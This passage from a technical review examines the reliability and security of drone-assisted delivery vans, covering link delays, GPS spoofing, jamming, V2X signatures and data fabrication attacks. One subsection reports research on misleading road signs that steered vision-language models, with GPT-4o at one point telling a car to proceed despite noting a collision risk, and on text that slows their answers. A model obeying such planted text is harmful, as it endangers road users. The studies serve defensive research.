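*Griffin* tested delays of up to 400 ms. At 400 ms, sending raw images lost more than 30% of its detection score. Methods that send features still detected objects better than the car alone at delays of up to 200 ms, and kept an advantage in tracking up to 400 ms. An earlier version of the paper, with 205 scenes, gives exact scores for flights at 25 m. The car alone scored 36.6%. The score for sending raw images fell from 62.6% without delay to 51.0% at 200 ms and 41.6% at 400 ms, the largest drop, but it remained the highest. The score for sending finished detections fell from 37.7% to 36.3% and 33.9%, so a 200 ms delay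 was enough to cancel their small benefit.

Wu and Bai later tested their own method, with motion compensation, on the 25 m scenes. A 200 ms delay lowered the detection score from 65.3% to 59.4%, but the tracking score only from 68.8% to 68.4%. A match within 2 m counts as correct in the tracking score, so a car can be more than a metre out of place and still count as correctly tracked. A planner needs more accurate positions than that to decide whether a car is in the van's lane.

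Losing data did less harm than receiving it late. With half of the packets missing, most methods in *Griffin* still did better than the car alone. The team reasons that a missing packet removes information but does not put objects in the wrong place. In *Assemble the Puzzle* (2025), a method for cooperating cars scored only 0.6 points lower when 30% of its feature packets disappeared at random. A real link may instead lose every packet for several seconds when a building blocks the signal. If a lost packet contained the only detection of an oncoming car, the van's map may show a clear lane.

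The team also added random errors to the drone's pose, with standard deviations of up to 2.5 m in position and 5° in rotation. V2X-ViT and CoopTrack, two of the most useful methods under good conditions, did worse than the car alone once the position error exceeded 1.5 m. UniV2X kept its advantage throughout, although that advantage was smaller to begin with, and the team attributes this to its selective use of the drone's data. *MMUSV-Sim* reported a similar result for boats. At an error of 1.2 m and 1.2°, every cooperative method did worse than a single boat, and pose errors reduced performance more than delays of up to 600 ms. Delay is likely to matter more in traffic, since a car at 15 m/s covers 9 m in 600 ms.

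### Delay in real recordings

Li and colleagues tested delay by taking their recordings of a real car and drone and replacing the drone's current scan with one up to a second old. The scores below are for cars and trucks at an overlap threshold of 0.5.

| What the drone sends | Validation, no delay | Validation, delayed | Test, no delay | Test, delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw laser points | 51.3% | 30.9% | 45.4% | 24.6% |
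| Finished detections | 43.6% | 28.1% | 36.8% | 23.5% |
| Features (CoAlign) | 56.7% | 50.8% | 41.8% | 36.4% |
| Features (V2X-ViT) | 45.5% | 45.7% | 29.7% | 29.7% |
| Nothing (car alone) | 27.5% | 27.5% | 28.3% | 28.3% |

On the test recordings, a car that used delayed laser points or detections did worse than one that ignored the drone. Delay hardly affected V2X-ViT, which has a component that compensates for it. But even without delay, V2X-ViT gained only about a point from the drone on the test recordings, so its stability there means little. CoAlign's result is more convincing because it kept a clear lead over the car alone. Even so, if the car alone can score 47.1% on the validation recordings, as Wu and colleagues found with a better-trained detector, the delayed drone adds less than four points.

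A delay of up to a second is much longer than those in the 5G trials. As Li and colleagues describe them, neither the laser-point method nor the detection method adjusts old data to account for the delay. Sending a velocity with each detection would add very little overhead and might recover much of the loss.

The recordings also give a rough idea of real angular errors. Li and colleagues compared the boxes that annotators drew around the same objects in the car's and the drone's scans. The difference in heading had a standard deviation of 1.5°. Some of this must be annotation error, but a real angular error of that size would misplace an object 80 m away by 2.1 m. Hou and colleagues say the delays and pose errors in AGC-Drive are the main reason feature-sharing methods scored poorly even between two cars.

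Few studies examine how such errors affect driving. *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception* (2025), which does not involve drones, gives examples of collisions and attributes them to delay and pose error. For a vehicle guided by a drone, the link between a lower detection score and a higher risk of collision is still mostly inference.

### Weather, batteries and airspace

Wind makes a drone tilt and vibrate, and Hao and colleagues list sensor vibration among the problems of using drones for driving. *Griffin* includes wind, but the published scores do not separate calm scenes from windy ones. An operator therefore cannot use them to find the wind speed at which the drone's view stops being useful, which may be well below the speed at which the drone can no longer fly.

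The evidence on rain is weak too. In the AirV2X simulations, Gao and colleagues report that the best method, HEAL, scored 52.8% in clear weather, 39.3% in fog and 35.7% in rain. CoBEVT fell from 35.7% in clear weather to 4.7% in rain. These scores have the same flaw as those for night scenes. Each method's score for cloudy scenes is identical to its score for urban ones, so the effect of weather cannot be separated from that of location. The scores also combine data from cars, roadside units and drones, so they do not show how much rain reduced the drones' contribution, or whether a real drone could have flown in it.

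Battery life limits how long one drone can stay with a vehicle. Gao and colleagues describe hovering as the flight pattern that uses the least power, and patrolling a route as more demanding. A drone that can fly for 25 minutes, takes three minutes to reach the van and three to return, and then needs five minutes for a battery change would be with the van for 19 minutes of every 30, or 63% of the time. Continuous cover takes at least two drones, and the replacement has to arrive and align its data with the van's before the other one leaves. The drone can warn the van when its battery is low, so that the van doesn't start to pass a lorry just before the drone has to go.

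Airspace restrictions also cause predictable gaps, but better equipment, such as a bigger battery, does not close them. Li and colleagues could fly only in designated areas because of airspace policy and safety rules, which they note may have limited the variety of their recordings. A delivery route that crosses a no-fly area has a permanent gap in its drone coverage.

### Ingenuity's last flight

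A drone may also lose track of its own movement. Many drones estimate their speed by following features on the ground with a downward-facing camera, which is useful where satellite signals are weak, jammed or faked. The method fails if the ground has too few features to follow.

The crash that ended the flights of Ingenuity, NASA's small Mars helicopter, probably happened because its navigation system could not find enough features to track. According to Gizmodo's *The First Helicopter Crash on Mars*, Ingenuity became a scout for the Perseverance rover after five test flights. It is a rare example of an aircraft scouting for a ground vehicle outside a trial. NASA JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) describes its 72nd flight, on 18 January 2024, as a short vertical hop to check its systems and photograph the area. Ingenuity climbed to 12 m, hovered,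 and began to descend after 19 seconds. About a second later, the navigation system ran short of features. The helicopter hit the slope of a sand ripple while moving sideways too fast, then pitched and rolled so abruptly that all four rotor blades snapped.

Investigators had no black box or witnesses, and NASA JPL presents this as the most likely of several possible sequences of events. According to SpaceNews, Håvard Grip, the helicopter's first pilot, said that steep local slopes may have contributed to the navigation failure.

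Engineers had designed the system for no more than five flights over flat, pebbly ground, but on its 72nd flight Ingenuity was over steep, nearly featureless sand. The cause was therefore a performance limit, as defined earlier, rather than a broken camera. Its many flights over ground with more features had shown that the helicopter worked, but they were little evidence of how it would navigate over sand like this. Fresh snow or still water might cause similar trouble on Earth. A drone over a street normally also has satellite positioning, which Ingenuity lacked. If both methods fail, the drone gets its own position wrong, and with it the position of everything it reports to the vehicle.

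### How often the whole chain works

A vehicle that relies on a drone needs several things to work at the same time. If each is available for a certain share of the time and they fail independently, the share of time for which all of them work is the product. Assume 95% for the drone, 99% each for the radio link and for positioning, and 99.9% for the server:

0.95 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.999 ≈ 0.93

The van has the drone's view about 93% of the time, so it goes without for about 42 minutes in a ten-hour shift. This is lower than the availability of the weakest part, the drone, which is 95%. A perfect server would raise the total by only 0.1 points, while a drone with 99% availability would raise it to 96.9%. Keeping a second drone in the air, also with 95% availability, would raise the total to 97.7% if the two failed independently. The real gain would be smaller because wind that grounds one drone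 will usually ground the other.

The 95% is optimistic for a single drone, since the battery figures above would bring the total down to about 62%. The calculation also counts the drone's view as available whenever data arrives, even if the drone's heading is 2° off.

The risk to a van passing a lorry also depends on how the lost time is distributed. If the view fails once an hour for about four minutes, the chance that it fails during an eight-second pass is roughly 1 in 450. A van that makes 100 such passes a day would lose the view while in the oncoming lane about once every four or five days. If the same 7% of lost time comes as one-second gaps, there is one about every 14 seconds, and the van would meet one on a large share of its passes. The van could often use motion compensation to cover a one-second gap, but after four minutes the drone's last picture is useless.

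## Attacks on the drone, the radio link and the remote servers

A van that loses its drone's view at random will rarely lose it while in the oncoming lane, but an attacker with a radio jammer can wait until the van pulls out. Attackers can also feed the drone a false position or send commands in the operator's name, which wear and bad weather cannot do. This section covers only attacks by outsiders, not false data from a participant with valid credentials.

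### Satellite positioning

Navigation satellites orbit about 20,000 km up, so their signals are very weak when they reach the ground. A *jammer* drowns out these signals with radio noise, so the receiver can't calculate its position. A *spoofer* transmits imitation signals that make the receiver calculate a position chosen by the attacker. Jamming is easier to carry out but easier to notice. A jammed drone can report that it has lost its position and land, though the van then loses the drone's view. A spoofed drone keeps sending reports that put every object in the wrong place.

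In 2012, a team at the University of Texas at Austin used a spoofer to make a small hovering helicopter drone drop towards the ground. A much smaller effect could mislead a van. If a spoofer shifts the drone's position 3 m sideways, an oncoming car may appear to be on the pavement. Unlike the random position errors in the *Griffin* tests, a spoofed shift can also stay the same between frames, so averaging does not remove it.

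Since July 2025, Europe's Galileo satellites have offered a free service that lets receivers check that navigation data is genuine. It stops a spoofer from inventing the data, but not from recording real signals and retransmitting them with a delay, and it doesn't protect against jamming. An array of several antennas can suppress signals from the jammer's direction, but it adds weight and cost, which matter on a small drone.

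A cheaper way to detect spoofing is to compare data from the van and the drone. A single spoofing transmitter normally makes every receiver it captures calculate the same position, so if the van and a drone 30 m away report identical coordinates, at least one is wrong. The van can also track the drone with its own sensors when the drone is in view, as in Southwest Research Institute's patent, or test whether the two lidar scans fit together when they overlap enough.

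### Misleading signs

A vision-language model processes pictures and text together and answers in words. Researchers are testing these models for situations that ordinary software handles badly, such as an emergency landing on an unfamiliar roof. The models also read any writing in the picture, so an attacker can influence them with a sign, without access to the vehicle or its radio link.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used software to search for signs that reliably made a model give the answer an attacker wanted. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model InternVL2.5, both now old. The table shows how often each model gave the attacker's answer. The first three rows use images that were not used in the search, and the last two come from tests with a small robot car and printed signs.

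| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a roof for a drone to land on | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Finding a particular car from the air | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Choosing a driving action | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on the vehicle ahead | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

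In the robot-car test, another vehicle blocked the way, so the correct decision was to stop. GPT-4o's written reasoning mentioned the risk of a collision, but the model still told the car to proceed, citing the sign. In a flight simulator, a drone had to choose between a clear roof and one strewn with debris. It always chose the clear roof when there was no sign, but landed on the other roof in 92% of runs when a sign was placed there. The results for InternVL2.5 overstate the attack's effect because the model often gave the attacker's answer even without the attack.

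The conditions favoured the attacker, who knew the model's instructions and could test signs on it beforehand. The model's answer was also the driving command. A separate collision check using lidar or radar, which cannot read signs, would probably have stopped the robot car. Such a check would not help a drone choose between two solid roofs.

Text can also slow a model down by making it write a longer answer, because these models generate answers piece by piece. Han, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, searched for text that made models write long analyses before choosing an action. They tested three models on 3,000 road images. Answers took up to 6.96 times as long as usual, and up to 4.74 times as long with a printed sign. If a model normally answers in one second, a van moving at 5 m/s could travel about 24 m before the answer arrived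 with the printed sign, instead of 5 m. A time limit caps the delay, but the van then needs a safe action for when it has no answer.

Removing all text from the picture is a poor defence because many genuine road signs are text. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, tested seven models with genuine warnings and misleading instructions. They found that six existing defences also made models ignore many of the genuine warnings. Their own defence uses one model to list the instructions in the scene, a second to judge whether to follow them, and a third to plan the action. With this defence, GPT-5 followed 97% of the genuine warnings, up from 3.7%, and none of the misleading instructions. A small DeepSeek model still followed only 38% of the warnings.

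Most of these tests involved image editing and household tasks, with driving and drone landing included only as case studies. Running three models in turn also takes longer than running one, so the method may be too slow for decisions that a vehicle must make in a fraction of a second.

### The drone's command link

The command link carries flight instructions to the drone. If the drone accepts any correctly formatted command on its frequency, an attacker can take it over and point its camera away from the road or fly it into traffic. Authentication prevents this. The operator's transmitter uses a secret key to compute a short code for each command, and the drone rejects commands with the wrong code. The codes add little data, but the operator has to protect the keys and replace them if a controller goes missing.

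A jammer can disrupt the radio link without the cryptographic key, because it only has to produce a strong enough signal at the drone's receiver. In open air, received power falls with the square of the distance, so a jammer 100 m from the drone can produce as strong a signal at the receiver as a transmitter 1 km away, with a hundredth of the power.

### Ground robots in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the largest test so far of ground robots and drones under jamming. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that Ukrainian ground robots had carried out more than 100,000 front-line missions by 20 August 2026. In one brigade, about 19 in 20 tasks were supply runs or evacuations. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) explains that human operators still control most of the robots and need a constant link to them. The war therefore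 provides more evidence about radio links than about automated driving.

Drones let operators see these robots' surroundings. *The Evolution of Ground Drones* (Hill, 2026) describes early robots in the Khartiia brigade that had no cameras, so operators steered them using video from a drone overhead. The drone was essential, since an operator who lost its video could no longer see where the robot was going. Drones remain important, and robot operators have to stay in frequent contact with the pilots of the drones above, according to Defense One (2026).

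Losing the control link can end a mission. Euromaidan Press' *Problem with Ukraine’s 25,000 combat robots isn’t hardware* quotes Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, who considers communication the hardest problem. He says that a robot without its control channel either stops or goes out of control. Hills, buildings and trees block signals to a robot on the ground more than signals to a drone. A brief loss does not always end the mission, however. Bidochko describes a 12-hour evacuation near Pokrovsk in March 2026 in which a drone hit the robot and the link dropped briefly, but the wounded soldier survived.

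Crews use several kinds of link because each has a weakness. The Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, lists Starlink satellite internet, direct radio, fibre-optic cable and relay aircraft. It reports that operators still struggle to keep a reliable connection, partly because their own side jams them. Starlink speeds sometimes drop to 10 megabits per second, which is too slow for good video.

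Starlink is harder to jam than ordinary radio because it switches rapidly between high frequencies. In *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026), the military researcher Robert Tollast warns that Starlink is "not impervious", and that Russia is working with China on cheaper ways to block it than its present truck-sized jammers. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reports that crews need radio backups and airborne relays alongside Starlink. A fibre-optic cable is immune to radio jamming, but it limits the robot's range and can snag or break.

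Relays extend radio range. CEPA, a US think tank, describes a unit using a mesh network, in which each radio passes on messages for the others. The network usually reaches about 7 km, but can reach 30 km with a small aircraft carrying a transmitter. If the same drone serves as both lookout and relay, shooting it down cuts off the operator's view and the control link together. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several safeguards at once.

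A robot that steers itself depends less on the radio link. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*, reports that one drove almost 20 km with nobody steering, leaving its crew free to watch for mines and Russian drones. Soldiers had scanned the route in advance. Such a robot needs an up-to-date map instead of a constant link, and a new crater could make the map wrong. Noone notes that even drones with the latest machine vision have trouble crossing the churned-up ground near the front.

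Zia, Xiang and colleagues, in *Unifying Ground and Air*, review similar civilian proposals for drones that relay messages to cars during jamming, since a drone overhead often has an unobstructed path to the vehicle. They also find that researchers have mostly studied cars and drones separately and that joint testing is lacking. Ukraine offers practical experience, but a delivery van in a city faces far less jamming and no enemy fire. One Ukrainian officer told the Lowy Institute that robots fail to arrive four times out of five in some conditions, but he blamed Russian drones and rough terrain, so his figure doesn't show how often jamming alone would stop a van.

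### How a vehicle checks who sent a message

An attacker who can imitate the drone on its data link to the van can send a false picture of an empty lane. Two machines from the same company can prevent this with a shared secret key. In a V2X network, vehicles constantly encounter others they share no key with, so they use digital signatures. Each sender has a secret private key and a matching public key. It computes a signature from the message and the private key, and the receiver checks the signature with the public key. If anyone has changed the message, the check fails.

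The receiver also has to know that the public key belongs to an approved device. The sender supplies a certificate, a short file that contains its public key, its permissions and an expiry date. An authority that the receiver already trusts signs the file. A drone's certificate might allow it to report objects but not to claim priority at traffic lights, as an ambulance can.

Anyone with a radio could follow a car that always used the same certificate, so cars switch between several. In the US design, a car has about 20 certificates for each week. If an attacker steals the car's keys, the authority publishes a revocation list, in which one entry lets receivers recognise all of the car's remaining certificates. In the European design, the authority stops issuing new certificates to the car and lets the old ones expire. The stolen keys keep working until receivers have downloaded the list in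 the US design, or until the certificates expire in the European one.

A valid signature proves that the message came from a device with a certified key and that nobody altered it on the way. If the message includes the time, the receiver can also reject an old message that an attacker resends. But the signature does not prove that the message is true. If a spoofer has shifted the drone's estimate of its position, the drone signs a wrong report and the van still accepts the signature as valid.

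### Replacing the signatures

Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They did not name the algorithms, so it is unclear whether V2X is affected. They said the weaknesses do not affect the US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which are designed to withstand quantum computers, and they supported a faster switch to those standards. V2X will need to switch anyway, because its current signatures use elliptic curves, which a sufficiently large quantum computer could break.

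The new signatures are much bigger than the typical V2X signature, which takes up 64 bytes. Those from the smallest version of ML-DSA, one of the new US standards, take up 2,420. A car that sends ten messages a second would need about 194 kilobits per second for its signatures, compared with 5 today. On a channel of 6 megabits per second, a common rate for the Wi-Fi-based form of V2X, the signatures of 31 cars would fill the channel. A single signature would not fit in one of that radio's standard data frames, which hold up to 2,304 bytes. Engineers would have to split messages, send fewer of them, find a more compact signature or use more radio spectrum.

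The authorities would also have to issue new certificates, and some cars would need new security chips because the old ones cannot handle the new keys. During the changeover, new cars would have to accept the old signatures to use warnings from older cars, so an attacker who can forge those signatures could still deceive the new cars.

A company that owns both the van and the drone can switch to larger signatures more easily, because it can update both machines at the same time and a mobile link that can carry a drone's video has room for them. Forged signatures are also useful only while vehicles still accept them. An attacker gains nothing by breaking the signature on last year's traffic warning, whereas a secret email recorded today may still be worth reading in ten years. But a car sold with the old signatures in 2026 may still be on the road in 2040.

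### Accounts, servers and updates

An attacker who gets into an operator's cloud account does not need to forge anything, because the servers send the attacker's commands with valid signatures. The commands can reach the whole fleet at once, while a jammer affects only the vehicles within range. An attacker with a dispatcher's rights could send every van to the same street. One with access to the maps could mark a closed road as open, and one with access to software updates could change how the vans drive.

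Operators can limit the damage by giving employees only the rights their job requires and having a second person approve major changes, although this slows them down in an emergency. The vehicle can also check a server's commands against its own sensor data, as Waymo's vehicles do with the paths that remote workers suggest. Sensor data can reveal that a command would drive the vehicle into a wall, but not that a plausible address is the wrong one.

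Updates are also usually protected by a signature, and the vehicle installs only software that the manufacturer has signed. This fails if the attacker has stolen the signing key or altered the software before the manufacturer signed it. In both cases, releasing updates in stages limits the damage. If a company with 3,000 vehicles updates 1% of them first, a malicious update reaches only 30 vehicles before anyone has a chance to notice. But urgent security fixes also take longer to reach the other 2,970.

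### Suppliers who keep access

A supplier may be able to access a vehicle remotely long after selling it. Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and the surrounding region, tested this on two electric buses with human drivers and published the results in late October 2025. According to Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*, the operator tested a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and a three-year-old bus from the Dutch company VDL in isolation inside a mountain.

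Yutong could reach its bus over the mobile network through a Romanian SIM card to install updates and run diagnostics. The connection also gave access to the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that the manufacturer could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable, but Ruter did not report stopping or disabling a bus this way. The cameras had no internet connection, so they could not send out pictures. The VDL bus could not receive updates over the air, so an attacker cannot use that route, but a technician has to visit each bus to fix its software.

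In Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, Yutong says that it installs updates only with the operator's approval and that they cover comfort, display and diagnostic functions, not vehicle control. The claim about vehicle control is hard to reconcile with Ruter's finding about the power supply. An approval procedure also restrains Yutong's staff more than it restrains an intruder in the supplier's systems. Experts involved in Ruter's investigation found vulnerabilities in an update platform that Yutong and other companies use, and the platform's provider has since fixed them. An attack could potentially reach many vehicles, since Fortune (2025) reports that Yutong has sold tens of thousands across several continents.

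A supplier can also cut off a service deliberately. Noone reports that Starlink blocked the Russian military from using its terminals in February 2026, which gave Ukraine an advantage. A delivery company that depends on a single satellite or mobile provider could similarly lose its links, for instance in a dispute over sanctions or an unpaid bill.

The bus has a simple design, with only one outside connection to its critical systems. Ruter can cut that connection, or delay incoming signals long enough to inspect an update before it reaches the bus. Ruter is also developing firewalls and setting stricter security requirements for future purchases. It compares the buses' present functions to those of a 2016 car, and warns that the risk will grow as vehicles become more automated and their systems more closely connected.

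A driverless van that relies on a drone needs different defences for different kinds of data. It can hold back a software update for a day, but a drone's report is of little use after a few seconds, and cutting the connection removes the view the van needs. The van therefore needs one channel for updates, which somebody inspects before installation, and another for live data, which cannot change the driving software. Separate channels make the van more expensive to build, and false live data can still mislead the planner.

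## False reports from a trusted participant

In a data fabrication attack, a participant that the system accepts sends false sensor data or detections. For example, if an attacker takes over the software of a drone that the van already accepts, the drone's false reports carry valid signatures. The attacker can add an object to the data, remove one or shift one slightly.

Researchers have studied data fabrication almost entirely in groups of cars. Most of their defences compare what several cars report about the same piece of road. The van cannot make this comparison, because its only partner is a drone that reports on road the van cannot see.

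### Adding and removing objects

The best-known early study is *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, by Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023). They reproduced an older attack that put an average of 56 false objects into each frame, which is easy to notice. Their own attacks changed one chosen object and left the rest of the picture almost untouched.

The researchers assumed that the attacker fully controls one car in a group of three to five, that the other cars are honest, and that the attacker knows the detection network because every member runs a copy. They ran 300 simulated scenarios for adding a car and 300 for removing one, always within 30 m of the car they wanted to deceive. The table shows how often the attacks worked.

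| What the cars share | False car added | Real car removed |
|---|---|---|
| Raw laser points | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Features | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Finished detections | 98.7% | 0.3% |

When participants share finished detections, an attacker only has to add a box to its list to report a false object. Hiding a real car almost never works, because honest cars that detected it still report it. Raw points and features lack this protection because the receiver merges them before it looks for objects, and false data can then outweigh honest evidence.

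The team also recorded data with three cars at Mcity, a test site in Michigan, and replayed falsified versions of it to Apollo, Baidu's driving software. In one replay, a false car appeared in 76% of frames over five seconds, and Apollo stopped to give way to it. In another, the attack hid an approaching car from the deceived car as it merged, and Apollo reported a collision.

### How a consistency check works

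The same study proposed a defence called CAD, short for Collaborative Anomaly Detection. It works in five steps:

1. Each car divides the road into areas that it observes to be free, areas that something occupies, and areas that are unknown because they are hidden or too far away.
2. Each car sends this map to the others, along with the movement of each object, so that the receiver can adjust all maps to the same moment.
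3. The receiver looks for places that one car reports as free and another as occupied. It ignores small conflicts because honest maps never line up exactly.
4. It merges the maps and marks the remaining conflicts as unknown, except that it keeps its own map where the others contradict it.
5. It compares the merged map with the objects that fusion produced. A detected car in a free area is probably false, and an occupied area with no detected object suggests a removal.

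According to the paper's summary, CAD detected 91.5% of attacks with a false alarm rate below 3%. The detailed results give a detection rate of 81% to 84%, possibly because they also count failed attack attempts. CAD depends on good timing. When the team delayed half of the lidar frames by 100 ms, CAD detected 60% of false additions if it adjusted the maps for movement and 35% if it did not.

CAD can detect a false report about a place only if at least one honest car can see that place. This was rarely a problem in the simulated traffic, because the honest cars' maps together covered 95.6% of the area within 30 m of the deceived car. In the Apollo replay with the false car, the deceived car could not see the reported location, but a third car could, and its map exposed the fake when it was 15 m away.

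A check can also keep a record of each participant. A simple trust score is

trust = (a + 1) / (a + b + 2)

where a is the number of times a participant's reports agreed with the others and b the number of times they conflicted. A newcomer starts at 0.5, and a participant with eight agreements and two conflicts has a score of 0.75. Fusion can then give less weight to participants with low scores.

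*Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) uses a more elaborate version. Its software uses each participant's laser points to work out what that participant should have been able to see, so a car does not lose trust for missing something behind a bus. MATE also scores every participant, whereas CAD relies on the receiving car's own map. In simulations with cars and roadside sensors, MATE identified compromised participants with nearly 90% accuracy, but it runs on a central computer that everyone has to trust.

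### Shifts too small to notice

*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) presents PosePert, a later attack that only slightly changes the pose of a real car in the fused picture. A false car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide covers about 8 m² of road that honest cars report as free. Moving a real car half a metre sideways creates a conflict of only about 2.3 m², which is below CAD's threshold of about 2.7 m² in the paper's tests.

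A 0.5 m shift in an object's reported position matters because the vehicle uses successive positions to estimate the object's speed and predict its path. If a car in the next lane seems to move 0.5 m sideways in 0.3 seconds, its apparent sideways speed is 1.7 m/s. A prediction two seconds ahead would then put it 3.3 m to the side, almost a full lane. Tracking software smooths out some of this apparent movement, but in the tests, shifts of 0.5 m still led to tracking errors of about 1.4 m and typical prediction errors of 3 to 5 m.

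In these tests, the cars share features and the attacker controls one of them. The attacker knows the detection network, but not the software that tracks objects, predicts their paths and plans the drive. On single frames from OPV2V, a simulated dataset, and V2X-Real, recorded on real roads, PosePert shifted a car's detected position by 0.5 to 2 m and put it roughly where the attacker wanted in 75% to 94% of cases. The 2023 feature attack, adapted to the same task, succeeded in 9% to 19%.

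In longer scenarios, the attacker could shift a car by at most 0.5 m in each of three frames. The predicted path of the shifted car then came within 3 m of the deceived car in 19% to 50% of simulated scenarios, but in 7% to 11% of scenarios from real recordings. The paper's headline figure of "up to 50%" comes from simulation, so it probably overstates the danger on real roads.

The team also ran a simulator in which the deceived car reacts to what it detects. In 9 of 12 runs, it braked on a clear road because a neighbouring car seemed to be moving into its lane, and on average it lost about half its speed within a second. In 4 of 10 other runs, it braked late for a stopped vehicle that partly blocked its lane. In the worst of these, it was 0.1 seconds from a collision and could no longer stop in time. These are small samples, but few other studies measure how a false report affects a car's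 braking.

Existing defences mostly missed the small shifts. With thresholds set to allow 5% false alarms, CAD detected 5% to 13% of the attacks in the longer scenarios. Two methods that compare features, LUCIA and MADE, detected 4% to 8%, about as many as random alarms would. Both methods average differences over the whole feature map, and PosePert changes less than 0.3% of it.

Zhang, Zhang and Mao propose a defence called PoseGuard, which examines only objects that could affect the planned path. It compares each object's fused position with the car's own detection and, if they differ, compares the participants' features at that spot. It detected 58% to 84% of the attacks in simulation and about half of those on real recordings. PoseGuard mainly detects the amplification that PosePert normally applies to false features so that they outweigh those from honest participants. An attacker can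 avoid detection more often by leaving out the amplification, but the attack then succeeds less often. On single simulated frames without amplification, PosePert succeeded in 42% to 68% of cases, and PoseGuard detected only 9% to 15%.

### Turning the check against honest participants

A stricter check would catch more small shifts, but it would also flag more honest disagreements. An attacker can exploit this without sending any message. *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes objects designed so that lidar software detects them as a car from the side but tends to miss them from directly behind. The car behind then reports nothing there while the others report a car. All of them are reporting what they detected, but the check flags the car behind because it is outnumbered.

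This attack, TrustFlip, requires no access to any vehicle's computer. The attacker must know the detection and checking software when designing the object, and must keep the object in the right position on the road, for instance by towing it. The team tested the attack in 430 simulated OPV2V scenarios with two to five cars, and in real-world recordings from V2X-Real with the object's simulated laser echoes added.

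The table shows how often each defence distrusted the honest target car when tested with the object that worked best against that defence. The last column gives the rates with TrustReflect, the team's countermeasure, added. The figures for MATE are shares of ten-frame sequences, and the others are shares of single frames.

| Defence and data | No attack | TrustFlip | TrustFlip with TrustReflect |
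|---|---|---|---|
| MATE, simulated | 12.9% | 87.8% | 28.6% |
| MATE, real recordings | 27.8% | 55.2% | 24.6% |
| MADE, simulated | 9.9% | 52.1% | 9.2% |
| MADE, real recordings | 9.3% | 44.4% | 10.0% |
| LUCIA, simulated | 31.7% | 39.1% | 8.3% |
| LUCIA, real recordings | 29.6% | 40.3% | 8.3% |

Even with no attack, these defences distrusted an honest car in roughly one case in ten to one in three (first column), which is almost as troubling as the results in the second. LUCIA's result under attack looks mild partly because LUCIA was already so unreliable without one.

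Detection suffered less than one might expect from the accusation rates. Average precision fell by at most 6 points over the full set of scenarios, and by up to 13 when the team chose scenarios that favoured the attacker. Excluding the target car from every frame lowered average precision by 5 to 11 points, so the other cars can lose a good deal of useful information when they stop trusting an honest one.

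Liu and colleagues describe an underlying dilemma. A check that reacts to a single disputed object can catch a subtle lie, but an attacker can also use it to discredit an honest car. Ignoring such disputes makes a check harder to misuse, but then it misses the lie. ROBOSAC takes this second approach because it compares whole lists of detected objects, which one disputed object hardly changes. TrustFlip therefore rarely affected it, but ROBOSAC also detected no more than 5% of PosePert's attacks on single frames.

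A check can be poor at both tasks. MATE detected no more than 5% of those PosePert attacks, and it was also the defence that TrustFlip misled most often. It reacts strongly when a car fails to report an object, but hardly at all when the car reports the object half a metre out of place. An operator therefore has to test a check against each kind of false report, and measure how often it flags honest participants on real roads.

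TrustReflect has each car run the check on its own data before sending it. If the check finds something suspicious in an area, the car marks that area as uncertain, and the other cars ignore it when they calculate trust. This requires no retraining and adds only one field to each message. As the table shows, it reduced most rates to about their no-attack level or lower, though MATE still distrusted the honest car in 28.6% of simulated sequences.

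A dishonest participant can also misuse the mark by declaring an area uncertain and withholding what it detected there, without losing any trust. The paper's threat model excludes this kind of omission.

Evidence from physical objects is limited. The team built full-size versions of two of the shapes as they were before computer optimisation, and scanned them on a closed road with every vehicle stationary. The detector missed them from behind and detected them from the side, as intended. Nobody has shown the full attack in moving traffic.

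### When any participant may be lying

CAD falls back on the receiving car's own map when reports conflict. But an attacker can deceive that car's lidar directly, for example with a laser, and then the reference itself is wrong. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *All Vehicles Can Lie*, use the recent past as a reference instead. Traffic changes little in a fraction of a second, so the objects in one frame should mostly match those in the frame before. They measure this as

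similarity = M / (A + B − M)

where A and B are the numbers of objects in the two frames and M is the number that match. In their tests, similarity was about 0.8 without an attack and rarely above 0.3 during one. They set the alarm at 0.35.

After an alarm, the software splits the participants into two groups, with the most suspicious in one of them. It runs detection on each group's data separately and compares both results with the last good frame. If a group's result is similar enough, each member gets a good mark. The software repeats this over several frames and estimates the number of attackers as

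m = log₂(nN / G)

where n is the number of participants, N the number of rounds and G the total number of good marks. The formula relies on the fact that, with random groups, each additional attacker roughly halves the chance that a group contains none. The software then uses Bayes' rule, which updates a probability as evidence comes in, to estimate how likely each participant is to be honest. The team calls the method pseudo-random Bayesian inference.

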